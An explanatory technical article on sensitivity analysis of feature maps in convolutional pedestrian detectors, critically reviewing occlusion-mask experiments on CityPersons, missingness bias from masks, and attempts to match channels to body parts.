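# Sensitivity Analysis of Feature Maps in Convolutional Networks: Locating Learned Weaknesses, and the Limits of the Evidence

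## Feature maps, detectors and learned weaknesses

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a decision through many layers of simple arithmetic. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until its answers on a large set of labelled examples are mostly right. Automated vehicles use such networks to find pedestrians, cars and cyclists in camera images. A network's intermediate results are grids of numbers called feature maps. Sensitivity analysis of feature maps is a family of methods for finding out what the maps respond to and how much the decision depends on them. Researchers change the image or the maps themselves and measure the effects. The practical aim is to find weaknesses that a network learned in training before they cause an accident. For example, a pedestrian detector may work well except when something hides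 a pedestrian's legs.

### From image to feature map

In a computer's memory a greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, one per pixel, and a colour image is three such grids, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter (or kernel), across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, and the sum becomes one cell of a new grid. Take a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, and a filter of two rows and two columns:

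```
image patch     filter      feature map
 0   0   9      -1   1        0   18
 0   0   9      -1   1        0   18
 0   0   9
```

The filter covers four zeros at the top left, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, it covers a column of zeros and a column of nines, so the sum is 9 + 9 = 18. This filter therefore gives a large value where brightness rises from left to right and zero on a plain surface. It would give −18 on the mirror image of the patch, but many networks then replace that value with zero, so the filter marks only one kind of edge.

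The resulting grid is the feature map. Because the filter uses the same weights at every position, if a pattern moves two pixels to the right in the image, its response moves two cells to the right in the map. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) calls this translation equivariance. This property makes the grid a map, since a high value in one corner indicates something in that corner of the image. The weights are learned in training, but the first-layer filters often resemble the edge and blob detectors that engineers used to design by hand.

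A layer applies many learned filters, each of which produces one channel. The channel is a fixed part of the trained network, while a feature map is the grid of values that the channel produces for one image. A claim such as "this channel responds to legs" covers every image the network might receive, so one feature map is only a single observation of the channel's behavior.

The second layer takes all the feature maps from the first as its input. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes how a filter applies a separate small kernel to each input map and sums the results cell by cell. A 3×3 filter therefore has 27 weights over three colour grids and 576 over 64 feature maps. Each channel after the first layer can mix all the channels in the previous layer, which is one reason people struggle to name what a deep channel responds to.

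The grids also shrink. A filter can only slide until it reaches the edge, so an input of width *n* and a filter of width *k* give an output of width *n* − *k* + 1 (three and two give two, as above). *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works out the consequence for a deep stack: ten layers of 5×5 filters reduce an image of 240×240 pixels to 200×200, a loss of 30% of the area, all of it at the margins. Designers prevent this with padding, a border of zeros around the input. They also shrink the grids on purpose, by moving the filter *s* pixels at a time (the stride) or by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. With a padding of *p* cells on each side, *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2018) gives the output width as

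output width = ⌊(input width + 2*p* − *k*) / *s* + 1⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A 3×3 filter with padding 1 and stride 2 takes 240 pixels to 120, and three more such layers take it to 60, 30 and 15. As a rule of thumb designers double the number of channels each time they halve the width, so the network trades detail about position for a richer description of each place.

After those four layers, neighbouring cells of the 15×15 map are 16 pixels apart, and each cell depends on a square of 31×31 pixels, its receptive field. A pedestrian 50 pixels tall is therefore only about three cells tall in the map, which leaves very few cells for showing that a deep feature map responds to the legs and not to the hips.

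### From feature maps to boxes

A detector is a network that outputs boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score. *SqueezeDet* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2016) describes a compact detector for driving. At every position of the final feature maps, the detector has *K* reference boxes of preset shapes, and one more convolutional layer computes *K* × (4 + 1 + *C*) numbers, where *C* is the number of classes. For each reference box, four numbers adjust the box, one is a confidence value, and *C* numbers give the probability of each class if the box contains an object. With two reference boxes and three classes (car, pedestrian, cyclist), that makes 16 numbers per position.

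Two of the four numbers that adjust the reference box shift its centre by a fraction of its width and height, and the other two resize it. If the reference box is 40 pixels wide and the network outputs a horizontal shift of 0.1, the box moves 4 pixels to the right. If the network outputs 0.2 for the width, the new width is 40 × e^0.2, or about 49 pixels. The final score of the box is its confidence times the probability of its most likely class.

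This procedure yields far too many boxes, tens of thousands in the design of Wu and colleagues, and most are empty or duplicates. The detector keeps the highest-scoring ones and then applies non-maximum suppression, which repeatedly selects the best remaining box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. Other detectors first propose a modest number of promising regions and then classify each one, but they also finish by deleting duplicates. Deleting duplicates can cause errors even when nothing is wrong in the feature maps. For example, two people walking close together may produce two correct boxes that overlap so much that the detector deletes one.

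Engineers judge a box by comparing it with one drawn by a person. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and one is shifted sideways by 10 pixels, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. A shift of 20 pixels reduces it to 0.33. A common threshold for a match is 0.5.

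An object that no box matches is a missed object (a false negative), and a box that matches no object is a false alarm (a false positive). *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) counts a badly placed box as both, since the detector has reported something where there is nothing and missed the object beside it. The balance between the two errors depends on the cut-off score below which the system discards a box. If the cut-off is 0.5 and a half-hidden pedestrian gets a well-placed box with a score of 0.45, the system misses that pedestrian even though the feature maps registered something.

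### Learned weaknesses

Every detector misses some pedestrians, but a learned weakness is a systematic dependence, acquired in training, that makes a detector fail on identifiable kinds of input. One example is a detector that relies on seeing legs. If most pedestrians in the training images stand in the open, legs are a reliable sign of a person, and the detector can do well in training without learning to use other cues. It then misses pedestrians when parked cars, hedges or pushchairs hide their legs, though a driver would recognise them from the head and shoulders.

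*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) defines a systematic weakness using error rates. Each object scores 0 if the detector handles it correctly and 1 if not. The detector has a systematic weakness on a subset of the data if the average score there is significantly higher than the average over all the data. The objects in the subset must also share a property that people can recognize. A group made up of all the failures would have an error rate of 100%, but it would show only what the test had already revealed. "Pedestrians whose legs are out of view" is a useful group because a person can tell in advance whether a new image belongs to it, and can collect more such images for retraining.

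A learned weakness differs from random error in that its misses share a property that people can state. Random misses have no such property, so knowing a hundred of them does not help predict the next. The distinction depends partly on how hard people have looked, because misses that seem random may share a property that nobody has thought to label.

Hardware faults are also distinct from learned weaknesses. Radiation or leaking current can flip a bit in memory, altering a weight or an intermediate value. Qutub and colleagues distinguish transient faults, which vanish after a single image, from permanent ones, in which a bit sticks at 0 or 1 and corrupts every image that follows. Errors from a stuck bit can look systematic, but they arise because the network has departed from what training produced, and intact memory restores it. A learned weakness lies in the correct weights, so every vehicle's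 copy of the network has it and memory protection will not remove it.

A shortcut is a learned weakness in which a network relies on a cue that accompanies the object in the training data but does not define it. The standard example is a network that recognises cows by the grass under them and fails when a cow stands on a beach. For pedestrians, the cue might be the kerb or the stripes of a crossing. Legs are a borderline case because they are part of the person. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut more broadly, as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. By that definition, a detector that treats legs as a whole pedestrian has also learned a shortcut.

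### Why average accuracy can hide a weakness

A detector's average test score can hide a weakness. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, and parked cars hide the legs of 40 of them. A detector that finds 950 of the other 960 but only 10 of those 40 scores 96%, even though it misses three out of four of the partly hidden pedestrians, who may be about to step into the road.

The choice of test cases can hide the problem further. Researchers commonly report results on a "reasonable" subset of the data, which *CityPersons* (2017) describes as excluding every pedestrian with more than 35% of the body hidden. The CityPersons dataset is a widely used collection of street images with a box around each pedestrian. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) reports that its training set has 19,654 pedestrians, of whom about 56% are "reasonable" and 30% heavily hidden.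 A separate "heavy" subset covers those with between 35% and 80% of the body hidden, and both subsets omit anyone 50 pixels tall or less. A detector can therefore improve its main reported score while getting no better, or getting worse, at detecting the people it is most likely to miss.

Testing on more images of the same sort does not reveal shortcuts. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test sets, so a cue that accompanies the object in training also accompanies it in testing. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons, in which the stars always appear in two corners of the image and the moons in the other two. A rule based on position scores the same as a rule based on shape until the stars appear somewhere else. Revealing a shortcut therefore requires images in which the cue and the object appear separately, and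 somebody has to suspect the cue or have a method for finding it.

### Changing one thing and measuring another

Sensitivity analysis supplies such methods. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) defines it broadly as the study of how a model's inputs influence its output. The basic method is to change one thing and measure how another responds. Environmental modellers, engineers and economists used sensitivity analysis long before anyone applied it to image recognition.

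Local sensitivity concerns a small change around one input. In its simplest form it is a derivative, d*y*/d*x*, the rate at which the output *y* changes as the input factor *x* changes, with everything else fixed. Calculating this for a neural network takes little computation. In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016) estimate how strongly slight noise would disturb the output for a given image from a single backward pass through the network (the calculation that training uses to adjust weights), without altering the image. But a derivative only describes the output's behavior close to that input. For example, a detector's score might stay at 0.98 until a car hides 40% of a person's legs, then drop to 0.2. On an image with the legs in full view, the derivative is zero and does not reveal this weakness.

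Global sensitivity describes how a model's output varies over a whole range of inputs when several factors change together. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian whenever the head or the legs are visible. If an analyst starts from a clear view and covers only the head or only the legs, the detector still finds the person. An analyst who changes one factor at a time would therefore conclude that neither part matters, but the detector misses the person when both are covered.

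A common global measure, which Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain, is the share of the output's variance that one factor accounts for:

η² = Var( E[*y* | *x*] ) / Var(*y*)

Let *y* be 1 for a detection and 0 for a miss, and let an obstacle hide the head and the legs independently, each in half of the images. The detector then succeeds in three quarters of the images, and the variance of *y* is 3/16. The average of *y* is 1 when the legs are visible and 1/2 when they are hidden, and the variance of these two averages is 1/16. So the legs alone account for one third of the variance of *y*, the head alone for another third, and their interaction for the rest.

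The answer depends on the range the analyst chose. If obstacles hide each part in only one image in ten, the share of the legs falls from 1/3 to 1/11, although the detector is the same. A global result applies only to a stated set of conditions, and for a vehicle somebody has to decide which streets, weather and obstacles to include.

Saltelli and colleagues criticize most published sensitivity analyses for exploring almost none of the range they claim to cover. By their geometric argument, changing ten factors one at a time leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. An image has many thousands of pixels, so no test of a detector covers all the possible combinations. Every method has to choose a few meaningful changes, such as hiding a body part, and what it can find depends on that choice.

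Sensitivity is a weakness only when the output changes but the correct answer stays the same. A detector should stop drawing a box around a pedestrian when a wall hides them completely.

### Three links

To get from a feature map to a claim about danger, an argument has to connect image content to the feature map, the feature map to the detector's output, and the output to a failure in use. Scholbeck and colleagues treat systems of this sort as chained models, in which the output of one is the input of the next. For small changes, and where everything passes through one layer, the chain rule of calculus joins the part of the chain that lies inside the network:

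d*y*/d*x* = Σ (∂*y*/∂*a*) × (∂*a*/∂*x*)

Here *x* is some aspect of the image, such as how much of the legs is visible, *y* is the score of a box, and the sum runs over all the activations *a* in the layer. Each term is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. A channel may respond strongly to legs, but if later layers give its values no weight, that response doesn't affect the box's score. Two channels may also respond equally but push the score in opposite directions, so that their effects cancel.

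An experiment that masks a pedestrian's legs and records the feature maps measures only ∂*a*/∂*x*, or a coarse version of it. Setting a channel to zero and recording how the predicted boxes change gives evidence about the other factor, the channel's effect on the detector's output, but does not show what in the image activated the channel.

Whether a wrong output leads to a failure depends on factors outside the network. A vehicle does not brake on the basis of a single image. Qutub and colleagues point out that a tracking module usually follows the detector and can smooth out momentary errors. At 30 images per second and 50 km/h, the car travels about half a metre between images, so a single miss may matter little. Learned weaknesses are worse than random misses because their cause persists. A parked car that hides a person's legs in one image also hides them in the next thirty, while the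 vehicle travels 14 metres. Even then, another sensor may detect the person, or the person may be standing safely on the far pavement. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, has to account for all of this. The usual accuracy figures are little help because they pool objects across the whole test set, so a hundred false boxes in one image can count the same as one false box in each of a hundred images.

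## Masking part of a pedestrian and measuring the feature maps

Researchers can test whether a detector relies on a pedestrian's legs by covering the legs in the image, running the network again and comparing the results. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues at Bosch and the University of York did this with a network trained on street images, comparing its feature maps rather than its predicted bounding boxes. Their paper, *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), is mainly about how a safety case can justify its test evidence. It warns that ordinary test data can fail to reveal an "undue focus on lower body when detecting pedestrians". The measurements support the narrower conclusion that some channels in the network probably respond to the lower half of a pedestrian.

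### The occlusion test

The method is based on a test from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). The test used an image classifier, a network that gives a whole image one label. Zeiler and Fergus moved a small grey square across a photograph and ran the network at each position. Each time, they recorded the probability of the correct label and the total activation of one feature map in the last convolutional layer, the map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

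The two records agreed for a photograph of a Pomeranian. Covering the dog's face reduced both the map's activation and the probability of "pomeranian", and if a ball stayed in view the classifier predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to lettering, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. Recording only the feature map would have led to the wrong conclusion that the lettering mattered most. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to faces while the prediction depended on the dog, which Zeiler and Fergus explain by the classifier's use of many feature maps.

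The result also depends on the mask. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares square masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chooses 35 as a compromise between a sharp result and a smooth one. In some positions the mask raises a class's score, possibly because it hides an object of a competing class. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant that fills the square with random pixels instead of grey.

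Zeiler and Fergus also covered the same body part in several images, which is closer to what Burton and colleagues did later. In five photographs of dogs facing the camera, they covered one eye, then the other, then the nose, and finally, as a control, random places. They noted which feature values rose and which fell in each photograph, and counted how often the photographs disagreed. A low score means that covering the part changes the features similarly across the dogs. In layer 5 the eyes scored 0.067 and 0.069 and the nose 0.079, against 0.107 for random places. In layer 7 all the parts scored about 0.07, against 0.073 for random places. Without the random masks, the layer 7 scores would have looked as good as those from layer 5.

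### The experiment on CityPersons

Burton and colleagues started from the safety requirement that a detector must find pedestrians even when street furniture or a pushchair hides part of them. They trained SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, on the CityPersons images, then looked through its feature maps for channels that seemed to respond to the lower body. They credit the visualisation technique to a textbook by Chollet, but they describe it as tracing a feature map's activity back to the pixels, which closely resembles the description in Zeiler and Fergus.

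To check the channels they had picked, the researchers masked the lower half of every pedestrian the network had detected in the 383 Munich images in the CityPersons test set. They then compared the feature maps with and without the mask.

The comparison needs a rule for deciding when a channel is active. Burton and colleagues average the values of the feature map over the lower half of the pedestrian's box, and they count the channel as active if

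mean over the lower half of the box > mean over the whole map

Suppose a feature map has four rows and four columns, and the pedestrian's box fills the two middle columns. The lower half of the box is then the two middle cells in each of the bottom two rows.

```
unmasked          legs masked
0  1  0  3        0  1  0  3
0  2  2  0        0  2  2  0
0  6  5  0        0  1  0  0
0  4  5  0        0  0  1  0
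```

The mask lowers the average of those four cells from 5 to 0.5 and the average of the whole map from 1.75 to 0.625, so the channel changes from active to inactive.

The rule classifies a channel as active or not, without recording the size of the response. If three of the masked cells, rather than two, held a 1, their average would be 0.75, against 0.69 for the whole map. The channel would still count as active, even though its response in the lower half had fallen by 85%.

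Burton and colleagues report how often each channel was active:

| Layer | Channel | Active, unmasked | Active, lower half masked | Fall in points (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire5/expand3x3 | 108 | 80.68% | 25.0% | 56 |
| maxpool5 | 236 | 84.81% | 25.0% | 60 |
| fire6/squeeze1x1 | 5 | 81.62% | 14.67% | 67 |
| fire6/expand3x3 | 72 | 84.63% | 5.0% | 80 |
| fire6/concat | 264 | 84.63% | 25.0% | 60 |
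| fire7/expand3x3 | 74 | 80.29% | 19.67% | 61 |
| fire7/concat | 266 | 80.29% | 17.67% | 63 |
| fire8/concat | 20 | 85.3% | 18.33% | 67 |
| fire8/concat | 165 | 80.52% | 21.67% | 59 |
| fire9/squeeze1x1 | 49 | 80.95% | 20.5% | 60 |

The mask had a large effect on every row, between 56 and 80 percentage points.

### Ten rows, probably seven channels

SqueezeNet's layout suggests that the table lists some channels twice. *SqueezeNet* (Iandola, Han and colleagues, 2016) describes a network built from modules called fire2 to fire9. In each module, a "squeeze" layer reduces the number of channels, then an "expand" layer applies 1×1 and 3×3 filters side by side. The network joins their outputs into one stack, which is labelled "concat" in the table. A published implementation, Apache MXNet's *Source code for mxnet.gluon.model_zoo.vision.squeezenet*, puts the 1×1 channels first. Module fire6 has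 192 of them, so channel 72 of the 3×3 set becomes channel 192 + 72 = 264 of the stack, and both numbers appear in the table.

The same sum works for fire7 (192 + 74 = 266) and for fire5 (128 + 108 = 236), where the matching row is the pooling layer after the module, which keeps the channels in order. The original design has pooling layers after fire4 and fire8, but version 1.1 in the MXNet code has one after fire5, which fits the name maxpool5. Burton and colleagues do not mention an overlap, so this is an inference from the published channel counts. But three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and the unmasked figures within each of the fire6 and fire7 pairs agree to the second decimal.

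If the pairs are the same channels, their masked figures should also agree, because joining the outputs only copies the values. But the masked figures are 5.0% and 25.0% for the fire6 pair, and 19.67% and 17.67% for the fire7 pair. The software may have recorded one row before the network replaced negative values with zero and the other row afterwards, but that would normally change the unmasked figures too. Different samples or a copying error could also explain the mismatch. The fall to 5.0%, the most striking figure in the table, is therefore doubtful.

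Every percentage in the masked column corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 600 (14.67% is 88 cases and 20.5% is 123), but almost none in the unmasked column does. The two columns were therefore probably calculated from different numbers of cases, and may not cover the same pedestrians before and after masking.

A fall from over 80% to 25% or less is too large to dismiss on these grounds. But the table probably contains seven confirmations rather than ten. Modules fire5 to fire9 have 2,304 squeeze and expand channels in total.

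### What else could produce the same figures

Burton and colleagues picked these channels because they appeared to respond to lower bodies, so the high unmasked figures partly result from the selection. The paper doesn't mention using separate images to pick the channels and to check them. The fall under the mask is better evidence because the selection didn't guarantee it, but several kinds of channel would show the same fall.

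A channel that responds equally to every part of a person can give the same results as one that responds only to legs, because the rule compares the lower half of the person with the whole map and never with the upper half. In the 4×4 example, the first channel might hold a 4 in all eight cells of the box and zeros elsewhere. The lower half then averages 4 and the whole map 2, so the channel counts as active. When a mask covers the legs, the lower half drops to 0 and the whole map to 1, so the channel counts as inactive, as a channel that responds only to legs would.

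A simple edge detector might also pass this test. Street images contain large plain areas, such as sky and road, where the 2×2 filter described earlier gives zero, and these lower the map's average. The outlines of trousers and shoes would therefore often raise the response in the lower half of a pedestrian's box above that average. A flat-colour mask removes every edge inside it, so the response there falls to zero whether the mask covers legs, a hedge or a shop window.

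Burton and colleagues did not mask the upper body or the background, so their figures cannot distinguish between these cases. They presumably ruled out the crudest cases by inspecting the maps, and some of the seven channels probably do respond mainly to lower bodies. But the experiment did not measure selectivity, which is how much more strongly a channel responds to one part than to others.

Another problem is that the researchers used the network's detections, instead of human labels, to choose which pedestrians to mask. They may have done so because, according to *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd*, the CityPersons test set is only for online evaluation and boxes are provided only for the training and validation images. The sample therefore excludes the pedestrians who matter most here, those the network missed because something such as a parked car hid their legs.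 It also includes false alarms, such as a road sign in the paper's example image that the network mistook for a pedestrian and whose lower part the researchers masked too.

### From the channels to the detector

An undue focus on the lower body would mean that the detector relies so heavily on legs that it misses people whose legs are hidden. Burton and colleagues don't report how many pedestrians the network missed after masking. Their experiment measures how masking changes the activations, but not how those changes affect the predicted boxes. Activations and outputs can respond differently to masking: in Zeiler and Fergus's test on the car image, the strongest feature map and the classifier's output were most sensitive to different parts of the image.

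The example image may count against the claim. According to its caption, the researchers masked the lower part of the predictions and the network predicted the woman correctly. If the network received the masked image, it detected her with her lower half masked, but if the caption describes its prediction on the original image, the example is not evidence either way.

A good detector should respond to legs as well as heads, shoulders and arms, and find the person from whichever parts are visible, so a strong response to legs is not a fault in itself. It was found in only seven of 2,304 channels, and many of the others could respond to other parts. An earlier manuscript of the paper by Burton and colleagues contains the more modest conclusion that the network "is sensitive to particular body parts", but the accepted version omits that sentence.

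Burton and colleagues defend their approach by arguing, correctly, that predictions alone don't show what caused them. A list of missed pedestrians would be more useful with an explanation. But we can't tell whether anything has gone wrong by looking only at activations. The paper suggests retraining particular layers, or the whole network, as a possible remedy. Retraining would be premature until someone has counted the missed pedestrians.

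The suspicion is still worth taking seriously, because *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that detectors trained on CityPersons do worst when real obstacles hide the lower body. At a confidence cut-off of 0.25, hiding a lower-body joint (hip, knee or ankle) was associated with an average difference in miss rate of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 points for the shoulder, elbow and wrist, and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose. The detectors had this weakness even though they had many partly hidden people to learn from. According to *CityPersons*, fewer than 30% of the pedestrians in the dataset are fully visible, compared with more than 60% in the older Caltech dataset.

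These figures compare groups of pedestrians who may differ in other ways. A parked car that hides someone's knees usually hides the feet too, and often the hips, while someone whose nose is hidden may be facing away from the camera. Part of the gap may therefore come from how much of the body is hidden rather than which part. The detectors in the same paper also missed pedestrians with aligned legs significantly more often than others, which suggests that the shape of the legs matters and not just the visible area. This result is less open to the same objection, though people with aligned legs may also differ in how they face the camera.

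*The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) takes the hidden area into account, though for heads instead of legs. It divides 820 pedestrians by whether the head is visible and tests three detectors on both groups at increasing levels of occlusion. Performance declined in both groups, and the paper concludes from this that the detectors have no bias towards visible heads. This is weak support, since performance could decline in both groups and still be worse in one of them at every level. A bias would appear as a gap between the groups at the same level of occlusion, and measuring that gap for legs would bear directly on the claim of Burton and colleagues.

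### The mask as an unfamiliar input

A pedestrian with a rectangle over her legs looks different from one behind a car, and the ordinary photographs used to train a detector contain few such rectangles. A convolutional network multiplies the masked pixels' values by its filter weights like any others, so the mask adds information as well as removing it.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They divided photographs into 16×16-pixel patches, blacked out more and more of them, and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier. The predictions drifted towards labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which fit a pattern of black squares better than they fit the photographs. The predictions soon changed even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant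 patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

The colour of the mask also affects the results. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, a method that scores the regions of an image by switching them on and off, with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours hardly more than random rankings would. When they blacked out the top-ranked regions, the classifier changed its answers about as fast as when they blacked out random ones. The masks themselves had disrupted the classifier enough to hide any difference in importance between the regions.

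Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they process an image as separate patches, so researchers can delete a patch instead of painting over it. Jain and colleagues found that such a network kept its original answers even with large parts of the image deleted. SqueezeNet is convolutional and doesn't allow this, but it can be retrained. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out, the bias shrank and LIME's rankings became informative. But a retrained network has different weights, so a finding about it may not hold for the detector in the car.

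The problem has not gone away with newer networks. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan on which a vision transformer correctly reports a tumour. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, it reports a healthy brain, although the tumour is still in view. Following earlier work, they measure the bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer with masks and without:

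bias = Σ *p*(masked) × ln( *p*(masked) / *p*(clean) )

The sum runs over the possible answers, and *p* is the share of images that receive each one. If a network classifies half of the clean scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the shares stay the same, the bias is zero, but this does not prove that the mask is harmless. Ten scans could switch from "tumour" to "healthy" while ten others switched the opposite way, leaving the shares unchanged.

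Their remedy corrects the network's final scores without changing the network itself. They multiply the scores by a matrix and add a constant to each, choosing the numbers so that the answer for a masked image matches the answer for the same image without the mask. This takes little computation, and in their medical tests it often did as well as retraining. In a pedestrian detector, however, it could not correct activations of the kind that Burton and colleagues measured, because it leaves the feature maps unchanged. The correction is also fitted to reproduce the original answer even when the mask hides the evidence for it, so fitting it on pedestrians with masked legs could conceal the weakness that the test was meant to find.

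Jain and colleagues worked with classifiers of whole images, as did Sridhar and colleagues in their tests on scans. The size of the bias in a pedestrian detector remains an open question. A mask over the lower half of a person adds a sharp horizontal edge at the waist and a rectangle below it. If the detector then misses the person, the cause could be the missing legs or the unfamiliar rectangle. Each cell in a deep layer depends on a wide area of the image, so the rectangle can also change the network's response to the torso, which is still visible.

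### Control masks

Most of these doubts have a practical answer. Suppose researchers use masks of the same size, shape and colour on the lower body, the upper body and a patch of textured background. Each time they measure how far a channel's activation falls in the covered area. Different kinds of channel would then give different results:

| The channel responds to | Lower body masked | Upper body masked | Background masked |
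|---|---|---|---|
| Legs only | falls | little change | little change |
| Any part of a person | falls | falls | little change |
| Edges and texture | falls | falls | falls |

Burton and colleagues' experiment supplies only the lower-body column, where all the channels behave alike. The masks have to be the same size because Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on how much of the image is covered. Researchers should also measure randomly picked channels with the same masks, to see how unusual the chosen ones are. Choosing channels on half of the images and measuring them on the other half keeps the selection from inflating the result.

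The detector itself can be tested by masking labelled pedestrians, including those it already misses, and counting the misses under each mask. Suppose it misses 10 of 200 people without a mask, 80 with the lower half masked and 75 with the upper half masked. Hiding either half then does a lot of harm, but the legs matter hardly more than the head and shoulders. If it missed only 20 with the upper half masked, it would depend far more on the lower half. And if a mask of the same size on the background beside the person led to 60 misses, much of the harm would come from the mask itself rather than from hiding the body. Whether a dependence is "undue" also depends on what the detector has to achieve. Burton and colleagues require it to find pedestrians with *C*% of the body hidden, but they leave *C* open. A dependence on legs that causes no trouble at 20% could be unacceptable at 50%.

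Researchers also need to vary the fill, which they can do by repeating the test with several colours, random pixels, and pictures of hedges, cars and pushchairs pasted over the legs. An effect that appears with every fill is unlikely to come from the peculiarities of one. Pasted objects can introduce artefacts such as unnatural borders, so researchers also need to check the results against photographs in which real obstacles hide the same amount of the body. These photographs can't replace the masks, because distance, lighting and posture vary along with the obstacle.

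Even this full set of tests would not establish the role of the seven channels. A mask changes many channels at once, so a detector that misses people with hidden legs may be failing because of channels that Burton and colleagues did not list.

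## Matching feature maps to body parts and other concepts

Researchers can also study channels without altering the image or the network. They run a detector on ordinary photographs and check whether the high values in a feature map fall on legs, heads or other labelled content. This avoids the unfamiliar rectangles that masks add, and it covers every channel instead of a chosen few. It can show where a channel is active, though researchers have sometimes drawn further conclusions from it.

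### Body parts in a pedestrian detector

Zhang, Yang and Schiele (2018), in *Occluded Pedestrian Detection Through Guided Attention in CNNs*, looked for channels that respond to body parts in Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. They trained it on CityPersons, using the network VGG16 to compute the feature maps. They then ran it on one photograph of several people and overlaid the photograph with the feature map from each of the 512 channels in VGG16's last convolutional layer. Many channels were active in small, well-defined places, and the paper shows three of them, which respond to heads, upper bodies and feet.

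To count such channels, Zhang and colleagues needed to know where the body parts were, which CityPersons doesn't record. They used a separate network, trained on a dataset of human poses, that produces a heatmap for each of 14 points on the body. They converted each feature map to zeros and ones and compared it with the heatmaps cell by cell. They report that in each image, more than 30% of the channels (at least 154) correlated strongly with one of the 14 heatmaps.

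The measure behind this figure is faulty as the paper describes it. The paper compares two binary grids using XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives a 1 in every cell where they differ. It defines the correlation as the percentage of ones and counts 60% or more as strong. Under that definition, a channel correlates strongly with the feet when the two maps disagree in at least 60% of cells.

The researchers may have meant the percentage of cells that agree, but this measure has a problem too. Suppose a map has 100 cells and the feet fill four of them:

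| Channel is active in | Cells that differ (XOR) | Cells that agree | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feet and 6 cells around them | 6% | 94% | 0.40 |
| 4 cells on the head | 8% | 92% | 0 |
| No cells | 4% | 96% | 0 |
| All cells | 96% | 4% | 0.04 |

When channels are scored by agreement, the channel that is never active matches the feet best, and the head channel scores almost as well as the channel that detects the feet. This happens because most cells are zero in both maps, and each shared zero counts as a success. Any channel active in 36 cells or fewer would reach 60% agreement, wherever those cells were. Under the paper's definition, the best match is instead the channel that is active everywhere.

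The rule is also lenient because a channel has to match only one of 14 heatmaps, and it may match the head in one photograph and a shoulder in the next. A simple control would be to compare each feature map with heatmaps from a different photograph. If 30% of the channels still passed, the figure would reflect how empty the maps are. Without such a control, the best evidence in the paper is the overlays, which suggest that some channels follow body parts but not how many.

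### Does the repair confirm the interpretation?

Zhang and colleagues used their finding to improve the detector. They reasoned that if different channels represent different parts, the detector should rely more on the channels for the visible parts. They added a small network that calculates 512 weights for each proposed region, one for each channel. The detector multiplies each channel's values by its weight before classifying the region.

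To see why this might help, suppose a person's score is the sum of a head channel, a torso channel and a foot channel, each contributing 4. Hiding the feet reduces the foot channel's contribution to zero and the score from 12 to 8. Reducing that channel's weight then changes nothing, but raising the other two weights from 1 to 1.5 restores the score to 12.

The researchers tried three sources of information for the weights. In "self-attention" the small network receives only the detector's own feature maps. A second version learns to recognise four common patterns of visibility, such as "upper body visible", and a third receives the 14 part heatmaps. They also trained a detector that uses the heatmaps as extra features, without reweighting any channels. The table gives miss rates on the CityPersons validation images, averaged over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images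 and one per image:

| Detector | Reasonable | Heavy occlusion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Faster R-CNN | 15.52% | 64.83% | 41.45% |
| Weights from self-attention | 20.93% | 58.33% | 40.83% |
| Weights from visibility patterns | 16.40% | 57.31% | 39.49% |
| Weights from part heatmaps | 15.96% | 56.66% | 38.23% |
| Part heatmaps as extra features | 16.90% | 59.03% | 40.64% |

With the part heatmaps, the miss rate for heavily occluded people fell by 8.2 percentage points, but the detector still missed more than half of them. On the older Caltech dataset, weights from visibility patterns reduced the miss rate under heavy occlusion from 57.58% to 45.18%.

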